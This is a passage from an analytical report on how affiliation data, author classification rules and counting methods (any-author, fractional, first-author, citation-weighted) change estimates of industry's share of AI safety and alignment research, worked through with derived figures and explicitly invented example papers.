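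If 40% of the articles had no affiliation, the ten companies' share of the rest would be 5.3%. If another hundred companies had 20 articles each, the share would reach about 11% (both derived). These assumptions are generous, but the result is still far below the one-third share in Strauss and colleagues' data. Missing data can't explain that gap, so most of it must come from ETO's broader definition and longer list of institutions.

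In ETO's data, industry's share depends heavily on which institutions are counted. Google and Microsoft are the only companies among the ten most prolific organisations of any kind. Counting only those ten organisations gives an industry share of 16% (derived), five times the share of all articles that came from ten companies.

### Why the American share fell

ETO has published three editions of these data, and the American share has dropped sharply in each new one.

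| Period | All safety articles | American share | Articles with an American author | Chinese share | American share of most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% | About 12,000 (derived) | 12% | 58% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% | About 13,500 (derived) | 12% | 44% |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,300 (derived) | 21% | 11,829 | 12% | 30% |

In the latest edition, American output grew 66% between 2019 and 2024, while China's grew 365% and India's nearly sixteenfold. The field appears to be shifting away from the United States, and some of that shift is probably real.

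But the last drop can't be entirely real. The newest edition replaces 2018 with 2024, and since American output was growing, the number of American articles should have risen. It fell by about 1,700, so ETO must have stopped counting some articles that it used to count.

The cause is probably ETO's October 2025 update, which changed both its underlying sources and the model that recognises organisations. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes the new affiliation data as more accurate. If so, some of the old American affiliations may have been wrong. The new system could also be missing organisations that the old one found, or receiving fewer affiliations from its sources, and the published totals don't show which explanation is correct.

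If the number of American articles had merely stayed at 13,500, the American share would now be 24%. The change in the data therefore explains at least three of the nine percentage points lost since the previous edition (derived). The other six could reflect faster growth elsewhere, more missing data or both.

The Chinese share helps test the simplest explanations for the fall in the American share from 40% to 21%. If missing data alone had caused the fall, and had affected every country equally, the Chinese share would have dropped from 12% to about 6% (derived), but it stayed at 12%. If ETO's safety category now includes more ordinary AI research, each country's share would move towards its share of AI research as a whole. ETO's *The state of global AI research* put those shares at 18% for the United States and 25% for China in 2017–2022, so the Chinese share should have risen. Neither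 explanation fits the figures alone, but missing data combined with rapid Chinese growth would fit them all.

The same problem affects the company counts. Six of the ten leading companies are American, and they hold 74% of the ten companies' credits (derived). Whatever removed American articles from the data probably removed company articles too. A drop in the company share from an earlier edition to the newest would therefore be weak evidence that companies had cut back on safety research.

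## Dual posts, interns, students and fellows

On the invented paper about hidden goals, Brandt lists a university and a company. Both are easy to classify, but even a complete register of organisations would not settle which sector Brandt belongs to. The title page doesn't show how Brandt divides the working week, which of the two paid for the experiments, or who suggested the project. Whoever makes the count has to decide what an affiliation stands for before assigning Brandt a sector.

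### Four meanings of an affiliation

An affiliation may record who employs an author, where the author did the work, who paid for it, or which organisation set the question. These are usually all the same organisation for a full-time researcher at Google DeepMind, but often not for the five authors below. The entries describe typical arrangements, and individual cases differ.

| Author | Employer | Place of work | Funder | Who set the question |
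|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor with a part-time company post | University and company | Either | Either | Varies by project |
| Doctoral student whose paper came from a company internship | Company during the internship, otherwise the university | Company | Company | Usually the company host |
| Doctoral student on a company scholarship | University | University | Company, at least in part | Usually the student and supervisor |
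| Fellow with a company mentor | Often a university, or nobody | Fellowship programme | Often the programme | Often the mentor |
| Author who left a university for a company before publication | University, then company | University | University or a grant-maker | University |

Which meaning matters depends on why someone wants the industry share. Someone who wants to know where alignment researchers work needs each researcher's employer, while someone who worries that companies steer the field cares more about who chose the research question. Bosten and Kleinberg, who study conflicts of interest, argue that an academic who also has a company affiliation has a conflict by definition, so for their purpose Brandt belongs with industry. Aitken and colleagues reach the same result by reasoning that one company author probably gives the whole team access to the company's resources.

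Who set the question is the hardest of the four to observe, but some indirect evidence exists. In *I, Google*, Yue (2023) identified 3,965 AI researchers who worked with university teams and company teams at the same time, and compared the papers each person wrote in the two settings. The same researcher was more likely to work on language processing or engineering, and less likely to work on problems from medicine or physics, when a company was involved. This suggests that companies influence the choice of question, but researchers may also take their more commercial ideas to their company team, and the comparison can't fully separate the two explanations.

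Even a well-documented case can be ambiguous. Geoffrey Hinton took leave from the University of Toronto to join Google, where he co-wrote a famous paper on distillation, a way of making a small model imitate a larger one. Yue points out that smaller models were useful to Google, and that the company's data and computers let the team show that the method worked at scale. But the paper also continued Hinton's university research on neural networks, so the research question came from both Google and the university.

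### Four rules for one author

Most counts see only the names on the title page, so they need a rule for authors who list two sectors. There are four common ones:

- Both sectors: the author counts once for companies and once for universities.
- Half each: each sector gets half of the author.
- First named: the author goes to whichever organisation comes first in the list.
- Company first: the author goes to the company, wherever it comes in the list.

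The table shows how much each author adds to the companies' total. Under the both-sectors rule, an author who names a university also adds a full unit to the universities' total.

| What the author names | Both sectors | Half each | First named | Company first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor or intern: university, then company | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Intern, scholarship student or fellow: university only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
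| Job changer: new company, then old university | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Job changer: new company only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The four rules give different results only for people who name both sectors. An intern who names only a university counts as a university author under all four, which makes industry's share too low if the aim is to measure where the work took place. The same happens with the scholarship student if the aim is to trace funding, and with the fellow if the aim is to find out who set the question. The job changer who names only the new company makes the share too high, because the company gets credit for work done at a university. No rule can fix these errors, because the information needed isn't on the title page.

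For authors who do name both, the effect is easy to calculate. Let c be the fraction of authors who name only a company, d the fraction who name both sectors, and f the part of that second group who put the company first:

company first: c + d

half each: c + d ÷ 2

first named: c + f × d

both sectors: (c + d) ÷ (1 + d)

Suppose that out of 100 authors, 25 name only a company, 65 name only a university and 10 name both, and that 3 of those 10 list the company first. Industry's share of authors is then 35% under company first, 30% under half each and 28% under first named. Under both sectors, companies have 35 units and universities 75, so industry's share is 35 out of 110, or 32%. Some researchers would still divide by 100 and report 35% for companies and 75% for universities. That is fine if readers know that the two figures overlap, but misleading if someone subtracts one from 100% to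 get the other.

The rule for dual authors can affect industry's share of citations more than its share of papers. Yue found that papers at leading AI conferences averaged 115 citations if a company was involved and 38 if not. Suppose the 100 authors were instead 100 single-author papers, and the ten dual authors' papers were cited as often as other company papers. Counting those ten as company papers instead of university papers would raise industry's share of papers from 25% to 35%, and its share of citations from 44% to 62% (derived).

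### How many authors name both

The largest study of double affiliations suggests that few authors list both a university and a company. *The Rise of Multiple Institutional Affiliations in Academia* (Hottenrott, Rose and Lawson, 2021) analysed about 22 million articles from 1996 to 2019 by more than 15 million authors in 40 countries. In 2019, 15.9% of authors listed more than one institution on at least one article, up from 9.8% in 2001. In computer science the figure was 12.1%.

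Most of these people had two academic affiliations, such as a university and a research institute, so they don't affect the industry share in a count that treats both as academic. University–company pairs made up 4.2% of double affiliations in computer science and from under 3% to 4.6% in other fields. Since 12.1% of computer-science authors had several affiliations, this implies that only about 0.5% of all authors in the field named both a university and a company (derived).

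The true figure is probably higher than 0.5% of authors, because the database didn't identify every company. Another 15.2% of the double affiliations in computer science paired a university with an organisation of unknown type. When Hottenrott and colleagues looked up 100 unknown organisations, 20 were companies. If the same proportion held in computer science, the estimate would rise to about 0.9% (derived). At that rate, switching from the lowest-scoring rule to the company-first rule would add less than a percentage point to industry's share of authors.

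Multiple affiliations affect a larger share of papers than of authors, because a paper is affected if even one of its authors has several. In 2019, 24.6% of computer-science articles had at least one such author, about twice the rate among authors. If university–company pairs were as common among those articles as among double affiliations in general, roughly 1% to 2% of all computer-science articles would have had one (derived).

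These figures are likely too low for AI. Hottenrott and colleagues sampled journal articles, while AI researchers publish their main results at conferences. Companies also had a small presence in their data, where authors who named only a company made up 1.9% of author entries across all fields in 2019, down from 5.3% in 1996. Yue's 3,965 researchers show that dual posts are well established in AI, but not what share of AI researchers hold them. They wrote 77,847 papers, or about 20 per researcher (derived), so they could make up a larger share of author lists than of the workforce.

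An author who lists two institutions doesn't always hold two jobs. Hottenrott and colleagues point out that some authors list both an old and a new employer to recognise what each contributed. Hottenrott and Lawson (2021), in *What's Behind Multiple Institutional Affiliations in Academia?*, found that academics take on second affiliations for networks, prestige, resources, funding or personal income. Those who arranged a second affiliation themselves in order to do research often wanted contacts and equipment. Second affiliations that served other purposes were more often motivated by money, and they are weak evidence that the organisation had much to do with the paper.

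The order in which an author lists institutions is at best a rough guide to which one is the main one. Hottenrott and colleagues treated the first as the main one, and acknowledged that this may sometimes be wrong. Other counts start from a judgement about the main employer. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, for example, sorts teams by their authors' primary affiliations. This makes sense for a professor who spends one day a week at a company, but it leaves that day out of the count.

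Another option is to look at the rest of the author list. If a professor with two posts wrote one paper with university students and another with company engineers, it seems reasonable to credit the first to the university and the second to the company, even if the professor named both institutions each time. Yue's comparison relies on much the same idea. This method doesn't help with Brandt, who has one co-author each from a university, a company and a nonprofit.

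### The rule in Strauss and colleagues' data

Strauss and colleagues gave each author a single institution. They chose one of their five companies or six universities if the author listed one, and otherwise the first institution listed.

This is a sensible way to measure the output of eleven particular institutions, but it treats dual posts unevenly. A professor at Toronto, which isn't on the list, counts entirely for Google DeepMind if the paper names both, while a Stanford professor with a post at Nvidia counts entirely for Stanford. The list leaves out hundreds of universities but relatively few large AI companies, so cases like the Toronto one are probably more common, and the rule probably raises the industry share.

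Counting dual affiliations differently is unlikely to change the companies' share much. Companies held 255 of the 693 units of credit for safety papers, or 36.8%. Suppose a tenth of the company credit came from people who also named a university outside the list. Splitting that credit equally between company and university would lower the companies' share to 35.6%. Giving the universities all of it would lower the share to 34.4%, because that credit would drop out of the comparison (both figures are derived).

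As stated in the footnote, the rule doesn't determine which institution comes first for someone with two on the list, such as a Berkeley professor who also works at Google DeepMind. If 30 of the 693 units belonged to such people, the choice would move the industry share by about four percentage points (derived). Publishing the number of such authors alongside the share would be useful.

### Interns and company scholarships

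Internships are potentially a bigger source of hidden company involvement than dual posts. A student may spend a summer at a company, work on a problem that a company researcher suggested and use the company's computers. The paper may then name both the university and the company, or it may name only the university and explain in a footnote that the student did the work as an intern.

Yamauchi and Katsurai found that about 80% of joint papers between companies and universities have an academic first author, up from half in 2010. They conclude that universities lead most of these papers. But first authors are often students, and an intern who names only a university would look like a university researcher leading a project with company colleagues. Some of the 80% could therefore be work that companies started and hosted.

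The most direct evidence would come from footnotes. Someone could search the full text of a set of papers for phrases such as "work done during an internship" and count how many of the interns listed only a university as their affiliation. A program that reads only affiliation lines misses these notes, even when they are on the same page. The count would be a minimum, because not every intern adds such a note.

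Abdalla and colleagues instead looked up the CVs of the 681 authors from the ACL 2022 conference. About 37% were students. Among students with information online, 74% had held a company internship or won a company scholarship. The share was 81% in the United States, 75% in China and 65% in Europe.

If the 74% held for all the students, about 27% of the authors at the conference would have been students with a company tie (derived), close to the 30% who worked in industry. If a quarter of those students had written their ACL paper as interns, and none of them already counted as industry, moving them to the companies would raise industry's share of authors from 30% to about 37% (derived). The quarter is only an illustration, since a CV doesn't show which paper came from which internship. A student who spent the summer of 2019 at Microsoft may have written the 2022 paper entirely at a university.

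The 74% also combines internships with scholarships, which are different ties to a company. An intern usually works at the company, but a scholarship student may never go there. A count by employer or place of work would put the scholarship student with the university, and only a count by funder would move that student to industry. The combined figure doesn't show how many students would move under each definition.

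The CVs are also hard to read. In the repeat search for 20 authors, the two searchers agreed on whether someone had interned at a company only 71% of the time, and listed exactly the same companies only 43% of the time. These percentages must rest on fewer than 20 people, probably 14 or 7 (derived), because with 20 every percentage would be a multiple of five. That is too few to estimate the error rate well. Either searcher could miss internships, so the true number is probably higher than a single search would find. But students with company experience may be more likely to put a CV online, which would make the 74% too high.

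Industry also funds professors. Of the faculty members with information online, 66% had received a grant or award from industry at some point. The share was 72% in the United States and 38% in Europe. The share of their papers that companies paid for may be smaller, because a professor with one Google grant may write dozens of papers without Google's money. Hagendorff and Meding searched the acknowledgements of machine-learning papers whose authors had listed no company affiliation, and found a company mentioned in only about 15% to 20% of them, though these papers came from different conferences and earlier years.

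Even 15% to 20% could change an industry share considerably. If 60% of the papers in a corpus had only academic authors, counting every paper that acknowledges a company as industry work would add 9 to 12 percentage points (derived). This would include too many papers, since an acknowledgement may thank a company for a research grant or just an employee for comments on a draft. It would also miss funding that nobody acknowledged. Hagendorff and Meding found an explicit conflict-of-interest statement in only three of more than 10,000 papers, and note that their method can't detect a researcher with two posts who names only one.

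Research on social media shows how much a broader search can find. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) combined affiliations, disclosures and a wider search to look for industry ties among 1,210 authors. It found ties for only 21% of them, but in half of the papers. Even authors with ten years of industry support disclosed a tie on only about 58% of their papers. Alignment is a different field, so these percentages don't carry over, but industry ties could easily reach a large share of its papers too if a small number of well-connected people co-author many of them.

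Counting funders directly is better for questions about money. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) does this for AI research, and criticises earlier studies for relying on affiliations. A table with separate columns for employers and funders could list the scholarship student under the university in the first and the company in the second.

### Authors who change jobs

An author may change employers before a paper is published. Suppose Alvarez writes the paper at a university, then graduates and joins a company before the conference. If the paper lists only the university, it shows where Alvarez did the work, and if it lists only the company, it shows the current employer. If it lists both, Alvarez appears to hold a dual post.

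These moves don't cancel out if more people go one way than the other. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, an analysis of OpenAlex data, reports that leading AI researchers moved into industry in substantial numbers over the past decade, and that young, highly cited scholars were the most likely to go. Suppose 700 of 1,000 authors did their research at universities and 300 at companies. If 35 of the university authors joined companies before publication and 3 of the company authors moved to universities, counting by new employer would raise industry's share from 30% to 33% (derived).

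The CV study has a version of this problem. Searchers had instructions to record each author's current employer, and to take the employer from the paper only if the current one was unclear. A student who wrote a paper at a university but had joined Google by the time of the search would therefore count as an industry author. The 30% is a good measure of where authors were working at the time of the search, but it may be a little too high as a measure of where they wrote their papers. Searchers marked people with posts in both sectors as "DUAL" and recorded both places, which left the choice of counting rule until later.

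People who change institutions seem to be important in alignment research. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social-science doctoral students, mapped who writes with whom in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, which had 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. The students wanted to represent what practitioners regard as the canon, so they chose the papers by hand, starting from landmark papers and checking their selection against four expert reading lists.

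They then calculated each author's betweenness, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest chain of co-authors between two other people. Fewer than 10% of the authors had several affiliations across the papers, but these people made up more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. Most had moved in mid-career, and relatively few were graduate students who had published at a university before joining a company or nonprofit.

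The two percentages are consistent only if the top group is smaller than a quarter of all authors. Ten per cent of 1,815 is about 181 people, too few to be more than 60% of a quarter of the authors, which is 454 people. The group can have at most about 300 members, or a sixth of the authors (derived). This could happen if a large majority of authors tied at a score of zero, as one would expect if most appear on only one paper.

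Those one-paper authors also make the comparison look more striking than it is. Someone needs at least two papers in the corpus to show different affiliations across papers, and people with two or more papers connect more co-authors whether or not they move. It would be fairer to compare the movers with other authors who wrote the same number of papers. If the movers still connected more co-authors, that would be good evidence that changing institutions, and not just writing more, puts people at the centre of the field.

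A measure of industry's share can't assign these people to one permanent sector. A database that credits all of a researcher's papers to their latest employer would count years of university work as company work after a move to industry. Taking the affiliation from each paper avoids most of these errors, but not those caused by a move just before publication.

### Fellows and their mentors

Fellowship programmes make affiliations harder to interpret because several organisations share one project. MATS, the best-known example in alignment, pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors, many of whom work at companies or universities. A fellow who is also a doctoral student may name the university, the programme or both. If the mentor works at Anthropic and suggested the project, but the fellow names only the university, the university gets credit for work it may have had little to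 do with.

This came up in the discussion of the co-authorship study, which had found that universities were the most central institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the most papers, but ranked much lower on a measure that gives more weight to links with well-connected institutions, and the students described them as insular. A commenter objected that 200 papers was a small sample, since MATS alone had contributed to about 185, and that much safety research comes from fellowships whose mentors come from other institutions. This might explain why universities looked so central.

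The students agreed that the result could be an artefact, because fellows might list their graduate programmes and the data might therefore attribute "industry-adjacent" work to universities. They planned to check how common this was and to look for a way to identify which authors with several affiliations were mentors or had other links to fellowships.

The objection counts more against the universities' centrality than against the companies' insularity. Suppose three fellows from Berkeley write a paper with a mentor from Anthropic. The students' network then links Berkeley to Anthropic, more strongly than it would with one fellow. Listing the fellows under MATS would remove Berkeley's link, but Anthropic would still have one, to MATS. Anthropic's position would change only to the extent that MATS is better or worse connected than Berkeley. Adding the missing fellowship papers could change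 it more, because they would bring in mentors' collaborations that aren't yet in the corpus.

In a count of authors, counting the three fellows under MATS instead of their universities would lower the universities' share but leave industry's unchanged, since MATS is a nonprofit. Industry's share would rise only if the count also credited companies for setting the research question, in which case it would go from one of this paper's four authors to all four. Crediting companies this way is hard to justify from the affiliations alone, because some mentors let fellows choose their own projects, and some may mentor in their own time.

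It would be better to keep the fellow's affiliation as written and record the programme and the mentor's employer separately. The commenter noted that MATS and several similar programmes keep public lists of papers they have contributed to, so matching those lists against a corpus would find many fellowship papers even when the title page names only a university. Researchers could then report industry's share with and without those papers, and show how much any ranking of organisations changes when the programmes are credited separately.

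## Dividing a paper's credit between sectors

After assigning each author to a sector, an analyst must still decide how to divide credit for the paper. This is easy if all the authors work in the same sector. If they don't, the choice of rule can change industry's share tenfold. In Bosten and Kleinberg's language-processing papers, industry's share is 27.65% under one rule and 2.68% under another.

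### Five rules

Suppose a paper has n authors, and k of them count as company authors. The usual rules give companies the following credit:

| Rule | Companies' credit for the paper |
|---|---|
| Any-author | 1 if k ≥ 1, otherwise 0 |
| All-author | 1 if k = n, otherwise 0 |
| First-author | 1 if the first author is a company author, otherwise 0 |
| Majority | 1 if k > n ÷ 2, otherwise 0 |
| Fractional | k ÷ n |

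The industry share is the average of these credits over all the papers. Many other methods exist, and the review *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) points out that many studies don't explicitly justify the one they use.

Companies get the most credit for a paper under the any-author rule and the least under the all-author rule, so these two rules set the upper and lower limits on companies' share under the other three. The gap between the limits is the share of papers that company authors wrote with people from other sectors.

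### Reasons and objections

The any-author rule suits someone who wants to know how far companies' resources reach, since one company author may give a whole team access to them. But it counts a paper whose tenth author is a company researcher who commented on a draft the same as a paper by ten company researchers. Larger teams are also more likely to include a company author. If one author in ten worked for a company and teams formed at random, 34% of four-author papers would have a company author, compared with 47% of six-author papers (derived). Real teams form much less randomly, so the actual effect of team size must be smaller. Maganur and Kejriwal adjusted for team size when they measured collaboration, because the average team on their arXiv papers grew from 4.4 authors in 2021 to about 5.5 in 2025.

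Any-author shares don't add up to 100%, which *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) describes as a common criticism. In Bosten and Kleinberg's data, 27.65% of papers have a company author and 97.3% (derived) have an author from outside industry, for a total of 125%. Dividing the company count by the sum of the two counts would give 22%, but that figure is no longer a share of papers.

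The all-author rule picks out the research that companies do without outside authors. It is so strict that a company may think of a project, pay for it and supply nineteen of the twenty authors, yet get no credit because the twentieth is a doctoral student at a university. Färber and Tampakis (2023) avoided this problem in *Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications* by keeping joint papers in a separate group, since adding them to either side could have skewed their comparison.

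First-author counting is meant to show who led the work. Yamauchi and Katsurai use it because the first author of an AI paper has typically written it, so the first author's employer probably took the initiative. The method leaves out the senior researcher at the end of the list, who may have proposed the project, and it counts a company intern's paper as a university's if the intern lists only that affiliation. It also fails when authors list themselves alphabetically, as they often do in theoretical computer science.

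A majority rule credits a paper to the sector that supplied most of the team. This ignores minor contributors, but the result can depend on a single person. The invented paper about hidden goals has four authors. Two are from a company if Brandt counts as a company author, and two are from a university if Brandt counts as a university author. In either case, two is not a majority, but it is more than any other sector has. A study that gives the whole paper to the largest group would therefore credit it to industry or academia depending on how it classifies Brandt.

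Fractional counting aims to measure how much each sector contributed. It also counts each paper only once, which is why *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) uses it to compare countries. However, it assumes that co-authors do equal amounts of work, which they rarely do. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, accept this but argue that the errors largely cancel out over many papers, because an organisation that gets too much credit for one paper will probably get too little for another. They add that full counting, which credits every co-author with a whole paper, also treats co-authors as equals.

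Their reply is convincing for countries, but less so for companies. If company authors are usually senior advisers on student projects, equal weights will misstate their contribution in the same direction across papers, and a larger sample won't correct the error.

A sector's share also depends on whether credit is divided by author or by sector. If a paper has nine university authors and one company author, dividing by author gives the company 0.1 of the credit, while dividing equally between the two sectors gives it 0.5. Waltman and van Eck prefer dividing by author in a case like this, since the organisation with nine authors probably did much more of the work.

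### The same papers under different rules

Yamauchi and Katsurai don't report an industry share, but three can be calculated from their counts. Of their 20,549 papers from two AI conferences, 1,919 had both company and academic authors and 18,353 had no company author. The remaining 277 had only company authors.

- Any-author: 1,919 + 277 = 2,196 papers, or 10.7%.
- First-author: about 20% of the 1,919 joint papers, plus the 277, makes roughly 660 papers, or 3.2%.
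- All-author: 277 papers, or 1.3%.

All three shares are derived. The last is the least certain because its count of 277 is what remains after subtracting the other two groups, so it would also include any papers that the software failed to process.

Other sets of papers show similar gaps, though none is specifically about alignment. All the percentages are derived except Bosten and Kleinberg's two figures and the 44% and 23%.

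| Papers | Any-author | Rule in between | All-author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing, 2000–2024 | 27.65% | Not available | 2.68% |
| AAAI and IJCAI, 2010–2023 | 10.7% | 3.2% (first-author) | 1.3% |
| 100 papers from EMNLP 2022 | 44% | 23% (majority) | Not available |
| arXiv's AI category, 2025, adjusted for unknown affiliations | 36% | Not available | 9% |
| AI journals and conferences since 2012 | 7% | Not available | 2% |

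In the four rows with both figures, the any-author share is about 3.5 to 10 times the all-author share. In Bosten and Kleinberg's data, 90% of the papers with a company author also have an author from outside industry (derived). Someone could accurately quote this dataset to show either that companies dominate the field or that they hardly take part.

The fractional share between these limits depends on the proportion of authors on joint papers who work for companies. Maganur and Kejriwal assume half do when they estimate how common company authors are. On that assumption, industry's fractional share of the 2025 arXiv papers would be about 23%. If a third did, the share would be 18% (both derived).

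Fractional counting by paper also differs from counting authors, because each paper is worth one unit however many people sign it, and company teams tend to be larger. Among the 2025 arXiv papers with known affiliations, those written entirely by companies averaged 7.7 authors and those written entirely by academics averaged 4.8. If half the authors on joint papers worked for companies, industry would have 29% of the names on these papers but 22% of the fractional credit (derived).

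The rule can also change what company research appears to consist of, as it did for the EMNLP papers. Aitken and colleagues used the any-author rule for their main results and the majority rule in an appendix. Switching to the majority rule cut the number of industry papers from 44 to 23 and raised the number of academic papers from 50 to 72. They also counted claims to have beaten the best previous result, either outright or in a restricted setting. Industry had 33 such claims and academia 36 under the any-author rule, compared with 15 and 55 under the majority rule (totals derived).

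Most of that change comes from moving papers between the groups, but the rate of claims also fell from 75 to 65 per hundred papers for industry and rose from 72 to 76 for academia (derived). Aitken and colleagues describe the differences between the two rules as minor. This is fair for their main finding, that researchers rely heavily on models and datasets from industry, but not for the comparison of claims.

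### Why fractional counting raises one safety share

Strauss and colleagues give both unadjusted and fractional totals for the safety papers they studied, so their data provide the best available test of the rules on a subject close to alignment. The shares and the last row of the table are derived.

| | Companies | Universities | Company share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted papers | 383 | 795 | 32.5% |
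| Fractional credit | 255 | 438 | 36.8% |
| Average credit per paper | 0.67 | 0.55 | |

The rise looks odd at first, since fractional counting can only reduce a sector's credit. It did reduce both, but companies lost a third of theirs and universities lost 45%. The share compares the two groups only with each other, so it rises when universities lose more. As an equation:

fractional odds = unadjusted odds × (0.67 ÷ 0.55)

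The odds here, the company total divided by the university total, rise from 0.48 to 0.58, which corresponds to a company share of 36.8%. Dividing by all 1,178 papers would lower the company figure from 32.5% to about 22%, as the ordering of the rules requires.

Universities probably lose more credit than companies because their researchers write more often with people outside the eleven chosen institutions. If a Stanford researcher writes a paper with three colleagues at Oxford, Stanford gets a quarter of the credit and the rest drops out of the comparison. Some of the difference could also come from the papers taken from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. If those records named only the company, it would have received credit that belonged to outside co-authors, but the study doesn't explain how it handled these papers.

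Fractional counting also raises the company share across all the generative-AI papers, from 26.9% to 29.9% (derived). This calculation has to add the safety papers to the rows labelled "All Generative AI". Those rows leave them out, since the study's 9,439 papers are the sum of all four unadjusted totals. That is why the study gives companies 1,272 papers in one table and 1,527 in another; the difference is the 255 safety papers. Treating the 1,272 as the whole would put safety at 20% of the companies' research, when it is about 17% (both derived).

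In the unadjusted safety totals, a paper by Stanford and Microsoft researchers should appear in both columns, yet the columns add up to exactly 1,178, the stated number of papers. Either each joint paper went into only one column, or the 1,178 includes some papers twice. Double counting is quite possible, because the final dataset has a separate record for each pairing of a paper with an institution. If 100 papers were in both columns, there would be only 1,078 different papers, and 35.5% of them would have an author from one of the five companies (derived). Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between the two groups, so the true correction is probably smaller than in this example.

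### Leading a paper and appearing on it

The 2026 conference census ranked organisations both by the number of safety papers they led and by the number on which they had any affiliated author. MATS led the most papers, with 48, followed by Mila, the Montreal institute, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Company laboratories ranked highest when the census counted any affiliation, with Google DeepMind on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

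The census team looked for each paper's leading organisation by searching its first page and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, programmes and funders. A language model then checked the matches and chose the organisation that seemed to have led the work. A company qualified only if its authors led the paper, so one DeepMind researcher among university authors was not enough, but a fellowship programme could qualify as the host even if it appeared only in the acknowledgements.

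The team acknowledges that it deliberately applied a laxer rule to organisations that are not companies. It credited some papers to Mila because Mila members had co-authored or mentored them, but it did not credit papers to Anthropic or DeepMind on that basis. It says those two companies' shares would increase significantly if secondary authors counted.

MATS and Mila therefore get credit in the first ranking under something close to the any-author rule, while companies get it under something close to the first-author rule. Only six papers separate first place from third, so the ranking is weak evidence that MATS leads more safety research than DeepMind. The team also estimates that it missed around 10% of affiliations, which could easily change the order.

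A fellowship programme that the title page doesn't name could reasonably get credit, since it may have hosted the whole project. But the same argument applies to a company that hosted an intern. In a fair ranking, hosting would count for both or for neither.

Of the roughly 2,300 safety papers whose full text the team could retrieve, the three companies together appeared on at most 232, or 10%, and fewer if they wrote some jointly. They led at most 126, or about 5%, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can have led more than DeepMind's 42 (all derived). Including other companies would raise both figures.

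### Weighting papers by citations

All these rules treat a landmark paper and one that nobody reads as equals. Weighting by citations is meant to correct this:

citation-weighted share = Σ (citations × companies' credit) ÷ Σ citations

Weighting papers by citations can be combined with any of the five rules. When Strauss and colleagues combined it with fractional counting, companies had about 30% of generative-AI research papers and about 60% of the citations. Google DeepMind accounts for much of both shares. Without it, the other four companies would have 13% of the papers and 39% of the citations (derived). Companies' choice of topics doesn't seem to explain their citation advantage, because their papers were still far more likely to be among the most-cited 1% after Strauss and colleagues adjusted for topic.

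The choice of rule matters more once citations are included, because joint papers tend to be highly cited. Färber and Tampakis studied about 72,000 purely academic papers, which averaged 17 citations each, 3,800 joint papers, which averaged 70, and 1,500 purely company papers, which averaged 84. The shares below are calculated from these figures.

| Rule | Share of papers | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|
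| All-author | 2% | 8% |
| Half credit for joint papers | 4% | 16% |
| Any-author | 7% | 24% |

The highest and lowest shares differ by 5 percentage points for papers and 16 for citations. The any-author rule credits companies with every citation to a joint paper, even if nine of its ten authors work at universities.

These averages depend on a small number of papers. Google wrote about one in seven of the purely company papers but received most of their citations, and leaving it out halves the company average to 41. Leaving out Microsoft and Facebook as well lowers it to 24, still above the academic average of 17. In a separate sample from five leading AI conferences, purely company papers averaged 80 citations and academic papers 24, but the median for both was 5.

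Färber and Tampakis reduce the influence of such hits by scoring each paper from 1 to 6 by its citation rank. A paper in the less-cited half scores 1, and one in the top 1% scores 6, whether it has 500 citations or 15,000. Company papers averaged 2.34, joint papers 2.67 and academic papers about 1.91. Weighting by these scores would put the any-author share at about 9% (derived), much closer to companies' share of the papers than to their share of the citations. The weighted share seems a better summary of how widely other researchers use company work in general, while raw citations are better for showing who wrote the few most widely used papers.

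Neither method measures quality. Färber and Tampakis treat citations as a good proxy for scientific relevance, but not for whether a paper is sound, original or useful to society. Citations also take years to accumulate, so a citation-weighted share gives little information about the newest research.

A missing paper can change a sector's share of citations much more than its share of papers, especially in a small field. OpenAI's paper on following instructions is missing from Strauss and colleagues' data. Adding it would raise companies' share of all generative-AI citations only slightly, but it is an alignment paper, and the safety set is about a seventh the size of the full set. If each sector's safety papers had the same average citations as its other papers, adding the paper would raise companies' share of safety citations from about 67% to 77% (derived). It would raise their share of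 safety papers by about a tenth of a percentage point.

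## How the choices combine, and what they do to trends

A published industry share depends on all of these choices, and the effect of one choice can depend on the others. The ten papers below are invented to illustrate this, not to estimate real shares. Each has four authors, and the letters give their affiliations in order: C for a company, U for a university and D for both.

| Paper | Authors | Where it appeared | Definition that includes it |
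|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | CCCC | Company website | Narrow and broad |
| P2 | DCCU | Preprint, first author an intern | Narrow and broad |
| P3 | UUUC | Conference | Narrow and broad |
| P4 | UUUU | Conference | Narrow and broad |
| P5 | UUUC | Preprint by fellows with a company mentor | Narrow and broad |
| P6 | UUUD | Preprint | Narrow and broad |
| P7, P8, P10 | UUUU | Conference | Broad only |
| P9 | UUUC | Conference | Broad only |

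The narrow definition covers only alignment, and the broad one adds subjects such as fairness. Fractional counting splits a D author evenly between company and university, so companies get 2.5 of P2's four authors, or 0.625 of a paper. The any-author rule counts a D author as a company author. The first-author rule counts the intern on P2 as a university author, except where the table treats D authors as company staff.

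| What is counted | Any-author | Fractional | First-author |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten papers | 60% | 25% | 10% |
| Narrow definition | 83% | 37.5% | 17% |
| Conference papers, broad definition | 33% | 8% | 0% |
| Conference papers, narrow definition | 50% | 12.5% | 0% |
| All ten, dual authors as company staff | 60% | 27.5% | 20% |
| All ten, dual authors as university staff | 50% | 22.5% | 10% |
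| All ten, but the database lacks P1's company | 50% | 15% | 0% |
| All ten, but the sorting tool misses P2 | 56% | 21% | 11% |
| All ten, with P5's fellows credited to their mentor's company | 60% | 32.5% | 20% |

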